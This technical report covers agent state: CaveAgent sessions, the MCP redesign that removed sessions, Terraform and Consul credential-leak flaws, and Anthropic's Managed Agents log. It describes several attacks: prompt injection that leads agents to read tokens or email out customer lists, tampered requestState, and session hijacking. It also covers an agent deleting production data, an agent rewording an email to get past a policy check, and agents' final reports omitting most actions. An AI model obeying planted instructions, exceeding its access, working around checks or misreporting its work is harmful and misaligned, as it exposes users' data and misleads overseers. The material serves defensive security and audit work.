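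Overwriting is easy because all the code shares one set of names. If the agent names two tables `result`, the second replaces the first, which is lost unless another variable still refers to it. The risk grows when several agents share a session, which CaveAgent allows. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one agent defines a date-formatting function and another later calls it by name, expecting a different format. The second agent gets wrong dates, but an ordinary log records the call as successful. An attacker could leave such a function on purpose.

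Notebooks have a related problem called hidden state. *Plainbook* (2026) explains that deleting a cell does not delete its effects, so the visible code may no longer account for the variables. Mao and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem for agents because their history lists every cell in order, though they also warn that stale variables could cause hidden errors in longer sessions. Their argument assumes the model still has that history. By default, CaveAgent limits the conversation history to a length of 20, so the code that created a variable can drop out of the prompt while the variable is still in use.

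Hidden state also matters to auditors. CaveAgent's developers note that anyone can inspect the session's variables afterwards, whereas a log of tool calls shows only the calls and their text outputs. But a session holds the latest values, and an auditor may need the value a variable had when the agent acted on it. The developers leave an unalterable run history to future work. Without one, the auditor needs the initial objects, every piece of code in order and the results of any outside queries.

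### After a crash

Code that fails halfway can leave the session half changed. For example, a cell might subtract refunds from customer balances and then fail while printing a report. If the agent fixes the printing code and reruns the cell, it subtracts the refunds a second time. *CRANE-LLM* (2026) cites an earlier study in which about 74% of real notebooks contained cells that could corrupt the session in this way.

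A worse crash destroys the session. By default, CaveAgent runs the model's code in the same process as the developer's program, so a fatal error stops both. It can also run the code in a separate process, which lets the developer's program survive, but the session's variables are still lost when it restarts. Saving them to files works for tables, but not for objects such as open database connections. The CaveAgent paper acknowledges that files are better for checkpoints that must survive a restart. Tools that save whole running processes, such as Crab and DeltaBox, try to preserve more of the session.

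Even if the variables survive, the agent may not know how to use them. In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on examples from persistent sessions, then ran them in sessions that cleared all variables after each step. The main task was to inspect items and choose the most valuable set under a weight limit. With up to 80 tool calls per step, the agent reached 0.61 of the best possible value, compared with 0.77 in a persistent session, and used 4.4 times as many tokens. With 25 calls per step, it reached 0.07, compared with 0.66, because each reset erased its unfinished list and forced it to start over.

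The researchers then preserved the variables whenever the call limit interrupted a step, while still telling the agent to expect a reset. This removed the errors about missing variables after interruptions but recovered only 17% of the lost quality. Telling the agent which variables had survived made it restart less often but did not improve its final results.

The CaveAgent experiments test little of this. Some multi-variable tests check that an update leaves other variables unchanged, which covers one kind of accidental overwriting. The experiments do not cover data that changes outside the session, name clashes between agents or recovery after a crash.

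### Restricting the code

CaveAgent checks the model's code against a set of rules before running it. The rules can forbid particular imports, such as the library for running system commands, and particular functions, such as `eval`, which executes text as code. They can also forbid access to internal parts of Python that would let code get around the other rules. If a block of code breaks a rule, CaveAgent does not run it and returns the error to the model, which can try again. CaveAgent's developers report no tests of how well this check resists code written to evade it. In the documentation's examples, the developer using CaveAgent has to supply the rules.

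This kind of check doesn't limit what objects already in the session can do. One example in the documentation gives the model a live database connection. If the connection's login can delete tables, the model can delete them without importing anything forbidden. As in the Prisma case, a read-only login would prevent this. The documentation recommends running untrusted code in the separate process, but that alone doesn't limit which files or servers the code can reach.

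## The Model Context Protocol: why its sessions were removed

CaveAgent keeps data in a Python session that the developer controls, but many of an agent's tools run on other companies' servers. Such tools need a way to connect a call with data from an earlier one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for calling them, used to offer sessions for this. Each was a network session, a series of messages between a program and a tool server, and often didn't match the agent's task or the user's conversation. The version of 28 July 2026 removed these sessions.

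An MCP *client* is the part of the harness that connects to tool servers. It can start a server as a program on the user's machine or reach one over the web. Sessions caused the most trouble on the web, where a busy service runs many identical copies of its server, called instances, and a load balancer spreads incoming requests among them.

### The same search in both versions

Under the November 2025 version, a client had to complete a handshake before it could ask a server to search for something, as Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) sets out. In the handshake, the two sides exchanged their protocol versions and the optional features they supported. The server could include a session identifier in its reply, and the client then had to send that identifier with every later request. The server could end the session at any time. After that it answered with a "not found" error, and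 the client had to start a new session.

The session's data was usually held in the memory of the instance that had answered the handshake, so a request that reached another instance failed. To avoid this, operators configured the load balancer to send all of a client's requests to the same instance, or stored the sessions in a database that all instances shared. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) adds that if an instance crashed, its sessions were lost and the clients had to repeat the handshake.

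In the July 2026 version, the search is a single request that carries the protocol version and the client's features, and any instance can answer it. The request also gives the operation and the tool's name in its headers, the labelled fields that precede the body. A filter can therefore allow a search and block a deletion without reading the body, which was impossible with the Railway interface that the PocketOS agent used. According to the Model Context Protocol project's account of the release candidate, servers reject a request if its headers and body don't match.

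*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), enhancement proposal SEP-2567, argues for removing sessions. It lists five things that depended on a session, all of which had to be moved elsewhere.

| What depended on the session | Where it is now |
|---|---|
| Protocol version and supported features | In every request |
| A question to the user in the middle of a call | In the server's reply, parts of which the client sends back with the answer |
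| Application data, such as a shopping basket or an open browser | On the server, under an identifier that the model passes in each call |
| The list of available tools | Independent of the connection, so clients can store it |
| Subscriptions to changes | On a long-lived stream that the client opens |

### What clients meant by a session

The specification did not define when a session should begin or end, and clients handled this differently. Alexander reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, as Claude.ai did until recently. Most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until they closed, while web clients typically opened one for each page load. Almost no clients resumed an old session after a disconnection or a restart.

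A developer who kept a shopping basket in the session could not know how long the basket would last. With ChatGPT, it was gone before the agent could add a second item. With a desktop program, every conversation in the window shared one basket, which was lost when the program restarted. Such sharing could also let instructions from one conversation influence another, according to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP.

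Alexander's second problem is that a session allows only one scope. A stricter definition might have solved the first problem, but not this one. Suppose an agent starts three subagents (helper agents that each take part of the work) to research products for a single order. They should all add products to the same basket, but each needs its own browser because they visit different sites at the same time.

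| Arrangement | Basket | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| All three use one session | Shared, as intended | Shared, so they disrupt each other |
| Each has its own session | Three separate baskets | Separate, as intended |
| Each object has its own identifier | Shared, as intended | Separate, as intended |

In the last arrangement, the main agent calls the `create_basket` tool, which returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`. The main agent includes this identifier in its instructions to all three subagents. Each subagent then calls `create_browser` and receives a browser identifier that it does not share. To add a pair of shoes, a subagent calls `add_item` with the basket's identifier and the product code.

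Alexander's third argument is that sessions made clients fetch lists of tools repeatedly. Under the old rules, a server could change its list during a session, for example by adding a query tool once the agent had connected to a database, so clients had to fetch every list again for each new session. Twenty subagents that each used ten servers in their own sessions would need 200 fetches, whereas ten are enough if the lists don't depend on sessions. The query tool now always appears in the list and requires a connection identifier.

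Alexander also uses this point to argue against optional sessions, because a client could not know in advance which servers used them. This argument is less convincing, because servers in the new version label each list with how long it stays fresh and whether users may share it, and a similar label could have marked lists that varied by session. Hefner and Roth give a better reason for rejecting an optional handshake: developers would have had to build and test two ways of working in every client and server.

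### State under a visible name

An identifier like `bsk_a1b2c3` is a *handle*, a name for stored state that the model passes as an explicit argument in later calls. MCP treats handles as ordinary text. Many servers already used them for lasting objects. For example, GitHub's server returns a number when an agent creates a pull request (a proposed code change), and the agent supplies that number to update or merge the pull request. Alexander's proposal recommends also using handles for short-lived objects such as browsers.

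In its announcement of the final version, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project says that handles work better than session state hidden in the transport, because the model can see a handle and pass it from one tool to another. The announcement offers no measurements, but some of the advantages are easy to check by reasoning. A handle appears in a tool's result and so becomes part of the conversation, which most clients save. A user can therefore reopen the conversation on another device and have the agent continue filling the same basket. A plain log of tool calls also now shows an auditor which basket or browser each call affected.

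Like other external effects, changes to the basket remain when a harness returns the conversation to an earlier checkpoint.

### How many servers used sessions

Alexander supports the proposal with a survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, chosen at random and classified by a language model.

| Use of the session identifier | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| No reference to it in the application | 90.0% |
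| Standard code for matching requests to connections | 3.5% |
| Set up but never read | 2.8% |
| Application data stored under it | 2.5% |
| Routing by a proxy or gateway | 0.7% |
| Login or authorisation data tied to it | 0.5% |

Only the last three groups, 3.7% of the sample, used the identifier for a purpose of their own. This is good evidence that removing it would break few open-source projects, but weaker evidence about how much traffic would be affected, because the survey counts a hobby project and a heavily used service equally and leaves out private code.

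The 90.0% also doesn't mean that nine servers in ten are stateless, because servers that run on the user's own machine never had a session identifier, and Alexander describes them as the most common stateful kind. They can keep a browser open in memory for as long as the process runs. They still work after the change, but Alexander advises their developers to adopt handles too, since clients differ in how long they keep a process running, just as they differed in how they handled sessions.

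### What developers and models now have to manage

With handles, the model has to copy an identifier correctly into every call that needs it. Alexander replies that current models do this reliably with file paths, web addresses and commit numbers, but gives no error rates.

A handle can also be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation, as Codex does near the model's limit. The model then cannot reach the basket unless the server has a tool that lists the user's baskets, which Alexander suggests but does not require. If a session were still open, the next `add_item` would reach the correct basket even if the basket's contents had been dropped from the conversation. Alexander's argument that a model would also lose the contents of a session's basket is therefore only partly right.

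Servers also can no longer use the end of a session as a signal to delete old data. This signal was unreliable in practice, because some clients ended sessions after every call and others hardly ever did. Servers already relied on expiry times, and Alexander recommends stating them in the tool's description, where the model can read, for example, that a basket expires after 24 hours without use. An error that names the expired basket lets the model create a new one instead of repeating a call that will keep failing.

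Some operators also used session identifiers for analytics. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, first ran its server without sessions. This worked well, but the team could not tell which client was making which calls, so it began using session identifiers. Under the new version, operators can group calls by the authenticated user or by a trace identifier, a label that follows a request from one system to the next. MCP now standardizes the field names for such labels, so auditors can more easily reconstruct a call across several companies' software if each company's software passes the label on.

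The clearest loss is in error recovery. Under the old version, a server could number the messages in a long response, and a client whose connection broke could reconnect and request the ones it had missed. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records that this feature was removed. If a connection breaks now, the request is lost and the client has to send it again under a new request number. Hefner and Roth argue that resuming would force servers to keep a record of each request across failures, which the redesign was meant to avoid.

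On the web, a server must now treat a closed response stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. Under the old rules, a server should not have treated a disconnection as a cancellation. A retry can still perform an action twice, and TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

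### Asking the user in the middle of a call

A tool sometimes needs an answer from the user before it can finish, such as permission to delete three files. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth and McCaffrey, 2026) explains why this was difficult when a server ran as several instances. Instance A sent the question over an open connection and waited. The client sent the answer as a separate request, which the load balancer might deliver to instance B, and A then had to find out that B had received it. A also had to keep the unfinished call in memory while it waited, and the user might take days to reply or never reply.

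Under the new version, the server ends the call early by returning a result marked `input_required`. The result contains the question and, if needed, a block of text called `requestState`, which records how far the work has got. The client asks the user the question, then sends the original call again with the answer and an exact copy of the `requestState`. Any server instance can continue from there, because the request contains everything it needs.

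The server's record of the operation has now passed through a client that the server doesn't control. In an example from Körbächer (2026), *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the server's text records that the operation is at step 1, waiting for permission to delete files a, b and c. A malicious client changes the step to 2 and lists the system's password file in place of the three files. If the server trusts the text, it treats the deletion as already approved and deletes the password file.

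The example in the project's own release-candidate announcement was open to this kind of editing. Its `requestState` contains a step number and the names of three files, written in base64, a way of representing data as plain characters that anyone can decode. The final text of Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to treat the returned text as if an attacker had written it. If the text affects permissions, access to data or the application's decisions, servers must protect it against changes and reject it if the check fails. One method is an HMAC, a code computed from the text with a secret key. Only the server's instances hold the key, so a client that edits the text can't compute the matching code.

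Someone can still misuse an unaltered text, for instance by sending it twice or from another account. The specification therefore recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request under the same protection. Even this doesn't guarantee that a client uses the text only once, so the server still has to keep state for the operations that are most dangerous to repeat. For redeeming a voucher, for example, it needs its own record of what it has already accepted.

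The check also covers only the server's text. The client supplies the user's answer, and with a simple yes-or-no form the server cannot verify that a person gave it. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and such a form does not provide that.

The new design makes developers' code more awkward. Previously, a tool could pause in the middle of a function until the answer arrived. Now the function ends and later runs again from the top, so the code has to check which steps it can skip. Roth and McCaffrey concede that this way of programming is "less appealing", but it allows the same code to run on one machine or on many.

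### Long tasks

*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) describes an optional MCP extension, called Tasks, for work that takes minutes or hours. Such work suits neither an open connection nor a block of text passed back and forth. Once a client announces that it supports the extension, the server may answer any tool call with a task identifier instead of a result. The server must save the task durably before it sends the identifier.

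The client then checks the task's status at intervals the server suggests. If the task needs an answer from the user, the status shows this, and the client sends the answer in a separate message. When the work is done, the next status reply contains the result. A client should save the identifier on disk so that it can collect the result after a crash without restarting the work. The extension thus gives long tasks the ability to recover that ordinary calls lost when the protocol removed resumable streams.

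This recovery is possible only while the server keeps the task. Each task can have an expiry time, after which the server may delete it. A client can ask to cancel a task, but the server's acknowledgement doesn't mean the work has stopped, and cancelling doesn't reverse what the task has already done.

The new extension has no command for listing tasks. Without sessions, a server that does not identify its users cannot safely determine which tasks to list for each client. A client that loses a task's identifier therefore can't recover it through MCP, and the task may finish without any client collecting its result.

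### Adoption and a missing rule

The project released TypeScript, Python, Go and C# developer kits for the new version on launch day. AWS announced support in AgentCore. Supabase, a database company whose MCP server was already stateless, said the new prompts would let its tools ask users before running a query that deletes data.

Anthropic was slower to support the new version in its own products. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said at launch that support was still rolling out, and counted over 950 servers in Claude's directory. It put downloads of the MCP kits at more than 400 million a month, while the MCP project put them at close to 500 million. These figures indicate how widely developers use MCP, but they include older versions and don't measure how many servers have moved to the new one. There was no transition period in which one version supported both designs,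 so a client must use the old version with some servers and the new version with others to reach them all.

Chang and McCaffrey's proposal for Tasks requires servers to check, on every request about a task, that the client has permission to access it. Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) found that the published specification omitted this rule, although it copied the other three security rules in the same list word for word. A server could therefore follow the specification and still give a task's result to anyone who had its identifier, or let them cancel the task.

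The omission looks accidental. The project's list of conformance tests includes the rule but marks it as untestable, because the messages alone don't show whether a server has checked a caller's permission. The list also marks the rule that identifiers must be hard to guess as untestable, yet that rule is in the specification. Mindgard reported the problem to the maintainers on 30 July, two days after the release, and published it on 20 August (*The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension*, 2026). Until a server's developer adds the check, anyone with a leaked task identifier can use it much like a password to access the task.

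## Terraform's MCP server: credential leaks in both stateful and stateless modes

On 28 July 2026, the day the Model Context Protocol dropped sessions, HashiCorp disclosed two flaws in its Terraform MCP server, which lets agents manage cloud infrastructure. Either flaw could let one user's agent act with another user's credentials. HashiCorp rated the flaw in the server's stateless mode as more severe than the one in its stateful mode.

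The server lets agents use Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that creates or changes servers, networks and databases to match a company's written specifications. *Terraform MCP Server*, the project's description, lists tools for creating, updating and deleting workspaces, which are sets of infrastructure that Terraform manages together. Both flaws arise when a company runs one copy of the server over the web for many users, but not when the server runs on the user's own machine, as it does by default.

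### Why the server stored credentials

According to HashiCorp's bulletin, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN827* (2026), each user's agent sends the user's own Terraform token with every request to a shared server, so that Terraform can apply that user's permissions. To pass the request on, the server needs a Terraform client, an in-memory object that holds a token and uses it to call Terraform. The server cached these clients to avoid building a new one for every tool call, and looked them up by the identifier of the MCP network session.

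This cache held credentials, and whenever the server found an entry, it used the stored token and ignored the one that had just arrived. A cache like this is easy to overlook as state because it is only meant to save time, so emptying it should make the next call slightly slower without changing the result.

### Stateful mode: a borrowed identifier

Suppose Alice manages a company's payment systems and Bob can reach only a test system. The identifiers here are invented.

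| Request | Session identifier | Token sent | Cache before the request | Token used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's first | `s-71` | Alice's | Empty | Alice's |
| Bob's first | `s-88` | Bob's | `s-71`: Alice | Bob's |
| Bob's second, with Alice's identifier | `s-71` | Bob's | `s-71`: Alice, `s-88`: Bob | Alice's |

Bob's second request is *session hijacking*, in which someone uses another person's session identifier to act as that person. The server finds Alice's Terraform client under `s-71` and doesn't check whether Bob's token matches the one stored in it. Bob's agent can now do whatever Alice's token permits, although Bob never sees the token.

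Bob first has to obtain the identifier, for example from a log. The *Security Bulletin* (2026) from IBM, which owns HashiCorp, gives HashiCorp's severity score for this flaw, CVE-2026-16496, as 8.9 out of 10. The stateless flaw, CVE-2026-16498, scores 10 in IBM's companion bulletin. The scores differ only because attack complexity is high for the first flaw and low for the second.

### Stateless mode: no attacker needed

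In stateless mode, the server's MCP library did not give requests unique session identifiers. The cache still used the session identifier as its key, so it could not separate users. The table shows the missing identifier as a blank.

| Request | Session identifier | Token sent | Cache before the request | Token used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | (blank) | Alice's | Empty | Alice's |
| Bob's | (blank) | Bob's | (blank): Alice | Alice's |

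This time Bob sent his own token, but the server used Alice's. If his agent lists workspaces, it gets the ones Alice can see, so an agent told to delete unused test workspaces might choose from the wrong list. If Bob names a workspace that Alice cannot access, the call fails, and this puzzling error may be the first sign of the problem. If both can access it but only Alice is allowed to change it, Bob's change goes through, possibly without either of them noticing.

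With either flaw, Terraform receives only Alice's token, so its logs would presumably attribute Bob's actions to her. To find out what happened, an auditor would need a log from the MCP server that recorded both the token in each request and the token the server used.

IBM's bulletin on the stateless flaw recommended that operators who could not upgrade immediately return to stateful mode or limit the server to one trusted customer. Returning to stateful mode exposed them to the stateful flaw, but an attacker would then need a stolen session identifier. Operators already in stateful mode were told to restrict access to trusted users and treat session identifiers as sensitive.

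Stateless mode first appeared in version 0.2.1 on 11 July 2025, according to NewReleases' *github hashicorp/terraform-mcp-server v0.2.1* (2025). HashiCorp's bulletin lists that version as the first affected, which would mean the mode had leaked credentials since its introduction a year earlier. IBM's bulletins instead list 0.3.0 as the first affected version. None of the bulletins reports that anyone exploited the flaws.

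### Tying each credential to its owner

Version 1.1.0 fixes both flaws and a third that let a stranger make the server send its own token to an address of their choice. HashiCorp's bulletin does not describe the code changes, but IBM explains the stateful flaw by saying that the cache "did not bind cached clients to the token that created them". This suggests a repair that works in both modes. The server can include the current request's token in the lookup key, or more safely a digest of the token (a short code computed from it).

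| Request | Lookup key | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's, stateful | `s-71` and Alice's token | Alice's Terraform client |
| Bob's, with Alice's identifier | `s-71` and Bob's token | No match, so a new client with Bob's token |
| Alice's, stateless | Alice's token | Alice's Terraform client |
| Bob's, stateless | Bob's token | No match, so a new client with Bob's token |

An attacker then cannot use a stolen session identifier to reach Alice's credentials, and a missing identifier is harmless. The server could also drop the cache and build a new Terraform client for every call, which is slower but leaves no stored credential that it could use for the wrong user.

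MCP's guidance had recommended a similar check before the disclosure. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), written for the November 2025 version, forbids servers to use sessions for authentication. It also recommends storing session data under a combined key, `<user_id>:<session_id>`, and taking the user's identity from their token rather than from anything else the client sends. For a cache of credentials, using the token itself as the key is safer than using the user's identity. Alice might have one token that can only read and another that can delete. If the key contained only her name, an agent with the read-only token could get the Terraform client that can delete.

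The official Python library for MCP had a related flaw, and its fix is better documented. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), the library looked up sessions by identifier alone, so anyone who knew an identifier could send requests on another user's session. Version 1.27.2 records who created each session and gives anyone else the same "not found" error it returns for a nonexistent session, so an attacker can't use the error to test whether an identifier is real.

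How well this repair works depends on which identity the library checks. When many people reach a server through the same hosted application, the library may identify only the application. It would then separate applications from each other, but not the people using the same one. The advisory tells developers of such servers to make sure the check also receives the user's identity from the token.

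### Similar flaws in Consul and the MCP libraries

The day after the Terraform disclosure, HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-24* (2026) confirmed a matching flaw in the company's MCP server for Consul, a tool that helps programs on a network find and connect to each other. This server also cached logged-in clients by session, and in stateless mode it could use one user's Consul token for another user's request. Stateful mode was unaffected. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) on Consul gives this flaw, CVE-2026-16326, a score of 10 as well. Version 0.1.4 fixes it.

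The official Ruby library had the opposite problem, a weakness in how it handled sessions. GCVE's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026) describes the first of its flaws, CVE-2026-33946, published in March. The library kept one stream per session for sending results. If an attacker connected with Alice's session identifier, the library replaced her stream with the attacker's. The attacker then received the results of her tool calls, which might be confidential, and Alice received nothing. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33946* (2026) lists two severity scores, 8.2 from GitHub and 5.9 from the US National Vulnerability Database. They used different versions of the scoring system, and the database also judged the attack to be more complex.

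The March advisory reported that only two of the ten official MCP libraries, those for C# and Go, tied sessions to users, and recommended that all of them do so where possible. Version 0.9.2 of the Ruby library fixed the stream takeover, but OSV's *CVE-2026-67431* (2026), published on 29 July, lists that version as vulnerable to another attack. Someone with a stolen identifier could run tools in the victim's session because the library still did not check who owned the session. Unlike in the stream takeover, the victim would keep their stream, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-67431* (2026) warns that they would find the intrusion hard to notice. Version 0.23.0 fixed this vulnerability.

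The Ruby library's session handling also let an attacker exhaust the server's memory by opening sessions and abandoning them, because by default the library never removed a session unless the client asked it to, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-67430*.

The TypeScript library had a flaw that, like Terraform's, was most common in servers that developers had set up as stateless. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536* explains that some developers shared one connection object among all clients. This object recorded which connection was waiting for the answer to each numbered request. But MCP clients each number their requests from zero, so two users, Alice and Bob, can easily both have a request 5 in progress. Bob's request then overwrites the entry for Alice's, and the server sends her result to Bob. The fixed version, 1.26.0, raises an error if a developer reuses the object in this way.

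### Comparing the two modes

Four of these programs have advisories that compare the modes directly.

| Program | Stateful mode | Stateless mode | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform server | Affected | Affected | 8.9 stateful, 10 stateless |
| Consul server | Not affected | Affected | 10 |
| Python library | Affected | Not affected | 7.1 |
| TypeScript library | Affected if sessions share a server object | Affected if requests share a server or connection object | 7.1 |

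Neither mode is safer in every program. In the Python library, stateless mode is safe from session hijacking because there is no session to hijack. In the two HashiCorp servers, "stateless" described how the server exchanged messages with its clients, but the process still cached credentials. An operator who chose stateless mode to avoid the risks of stored sessions got the more dangerous flaw. Knowing what the process keeps in memory between requests, and how it controls access to that data, is more useful to such an operator than knowing which mode it runs in.

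Requests in the new version of MCP have no session identifier, so a server that moves to it and keeps Terraform's old cache design could mix up its users, as the stateless mode did. Alexander, whose proposal removed sessions, expects servers that tied login data to session identifiers to need mostly mechanical changes, but recommends a review because the changes affect authorisation.

### Handles need the same check

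Removing sessions does not remove the risk of hijacking, because a server can also fail to check who owns a handle. If it accepts Alice's basket identifier from Bob, he can change her order. Handles are also easier to leak than session identifiers because they appear in conversations. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that a handle that works like a "magic token with unlimited power" only moves the risk to another layer.

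Alexander advises that possession of a handle is not authorisation, and that a server with logins should check the caller's identity along with the handle on every call. Alexander compares this to Google Docs, where a document's identifier is visible in its web address but the sharing settings control who can open it. The proposal offers this only as advice, but the current version of Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication. It also recommends storing data under `<user_id>:<handle>`, the same kind of key it had suggested for sessions.

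A server without logins can't check who is calling, so anyone with the handle has access. For these servers, Alexander recommends handles with at least 128 bits of secure randomness and a limited lifetime. 128 random bits allow about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible handles. An attacker making a billion guesses a second against a server with a million handles in use would need about ten quadrillion years on average to find one.

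The proposal's example handle, `bsk_a1b2c3`, would be far too short for this purpose. Six lower-case letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations, and an attacker making a thousand guesses a second could try them all in 25 days. Alexander also suggests UUIDv4, a common format for random identifiers. The format fixes six of its 128 bits, but the 122 random bits are still far too many to guess.

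A handle's randomness doesn't help once the handle has leaked, for instance in a shared chat log, so Alexander advises developers to set its lifetime with such a leak in mind.

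## Anthropic's Managed Agents: keeping the record outside the agent process

The Terraform server kept users' credentials in the same process that handled their agents' calls. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, at first also kept credentials in the same *container* (an isolated environment for running programs) as the harness, the sandbox and the session, meaning the history of one agent's work on a task. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (8 April 2026) explains why the company separated these parts. Almost everything known about the service comes from Anthropic, but other researchers have tested how far anyone can trust the kind of log it is built around.

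### One container for everything

The first design was simple to build because the harness could edit files directly and engineers did not have to design connections between separate services. But if the container failed, the session was lost, along with any progress on a long task.

Faults were also hard to locate. Engineers could watch only a stream of events from the container, and a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same there. To tell them apart, someone had to open a command line inside the container, which often held the customer's data. According to Anthropic, its engineers therefore could not, in effect, debug the service.

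Code written by the model ran in the same environment as the access tokens. This made the service vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment, and could then use the tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. AI Engineer's *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026), based on a talk by Anthropic's Lance Martin, adds that unsafe behaviour has worse consequences when an agent can reach secrets throughout an unattended ten-hour run.

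### The log, the harness and the sandbox

In the new design, the session is an event log in durable storage. The harness keeps nothing that has to survive a crash. The sandbox is a replaceable container, which the harness calls like any other tool. A few commands connect these parts.

| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session's log |
| `getSession(id)` | Fetches the log |
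| `getEvents()` | Fetches a chosen stretch of the log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
| `provision({resources})` | Builds a new sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `execute(name, input)` | Runs a tool and returns its result as text |

Suppose an agent is repairing a program and the sandbox crashes during a test run. The harness receives the failure as an error from `execute` and passes it to the model. If the model decides to retry, `provision` builds a new container, for example by cloning the code repository. The conversation and the plan are still in the log, but `provision` restores only the starting files. The service also checkpoints a container when its session goes idle. Edits made after the last checkpoint would presumably be lost unless the agent had pushed them to the repository, although the model could use the log to repeat them.

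If the harness crashes instead, the log still ends at event 40. A new harness starts with `wake`, reads the log with `getSession` and continues from the last event. A tool call in progress during the crash is harder to handle, because the log contains the call but no result.

The log also limits how much information is lost when a long conversation is shortened. Like Codex, the harness can replace earlier turns with a summary, but the original events remain available through `getEvents`. In AI Engineer's example, a summary records that the tests ran but omits that one of them failed. The agent can still find the failure if it checks the log.

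The redesign also made the service respond sooner. Previously, every session had to wait for its container to start, even if it never ran any code. Now the model can begin while the sandbox starts, or without one. Anthropic reports that the time to first token, the wait before a response begins, fell by roughly 60% at the median and by over 90% at the 95th percentile. Anthropic does not describe the workload it measured, and the figures do not show whether whole tasks finish sooner.

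### Access tokens outside the sandbox

Anthropic put the tokens where code in the sandbox cannot reach them. It chose not to rely on narrower tokens, the obvious safeguard in the PocketOS case, because restricting a token means guessing what a model cannot do with it, and models keep improving.

For tools on MCP servers, the service keeps credentials in an encrypted store called a vault. The model's call goes to a proxy, which also receives a token associated with the session. The proxy uses this token to fetch the matching credential from the vault, then calls the outside service. The harness never handles the credential. The proxy chooses credentials by session, as Terraform's cache did, so it must also correctly identify whose session it is serving.

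The arrangement for git is less clear. In the April description, the service uses a repository's access token to clone the code, then "wires" the token into the local git remote, the setting for where git sends changes, so the agent can push code without handling the token. Ordinarily, a token embedded in a git remote sits in a file that any program in the sandbox can read, and the April description does not explain how the service prevents this. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), published in June, lists GitHub repository tokens among those in the vault, which would solve the problem.

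A vault protects only the credentials that customers put in it. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file. If a customer's repository contained such a file, cloning the repository would bring the token into the sandbox.

An injected instruction can also do harm without stealing a token. Suppose an agent may read customer records and send email, and a support ticket contains hidden instructions to send the customer list to an outside address. The proxy receives two permitted calls from a valid session and attaches the right credential to each. Limits on the sandbox's network access would not stop the email, because it leaves through the proxy. The attacker gains no token to use later, which is an improvement, but still gets the list. To prevent this, Anthropic's customer would have to restrict the email tool's recipients or require a person's approval.

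### What the log has to contain

Anthropic says that the log contains every model call, tool call and result, and that a customer can reconstruct a whole run from it. This is plausible if the customer wants to know the order of the agent's steps, but an auditor may also need to know whether a step was allowed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history can show that an agent sent a message without showing which user request authorised the recipient.

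Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every event. The PocketOS deletion illustrates their purpose.

| Field | What it would establish about the deletion |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool call that the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | Whether any rule outside the model checked the call |
| Human approval | Who approved it, if anyone, and what they were shown |
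| Execution | The exact request sent to Railway |
| Effects | Railway's reply and what changed |
| Context | The files the agent had used, and whether it was acting in staging or production |
| Code | The versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation | Whether another agent had requested the deletion |

A log of tool calls and results records the proposed call, the request and the reply, but may contain little about the other fields. Even a list of the files an agent used does not show which ones influenced its decision.

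However long a log is, one missing field can leave an auditor unable to answer a question. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose first email fails a policy check. The agent changes the text, a person approves the new version and the agent sends it. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or worked around it.

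Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging it, including plans that the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it may raise privacy problems, and providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than PocketOS's later "confession" because the outcome could not have influenced it. However, such reasoning cannot replace the policy and approval fields.

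Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) observes that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products, such as medical devices. Whether it covers a given agent depends on what the agent is used for.

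### The agent's report of its own work

Developers often read only the model's final message and not the log that the runtime writes. Two studies compared these messages with the logs in SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Summaries are expected to omit details, but these reports omitted about as much in sessions that later needed human correction as in the others, so a developer cannot judge from the amount of detail whether the work went well.

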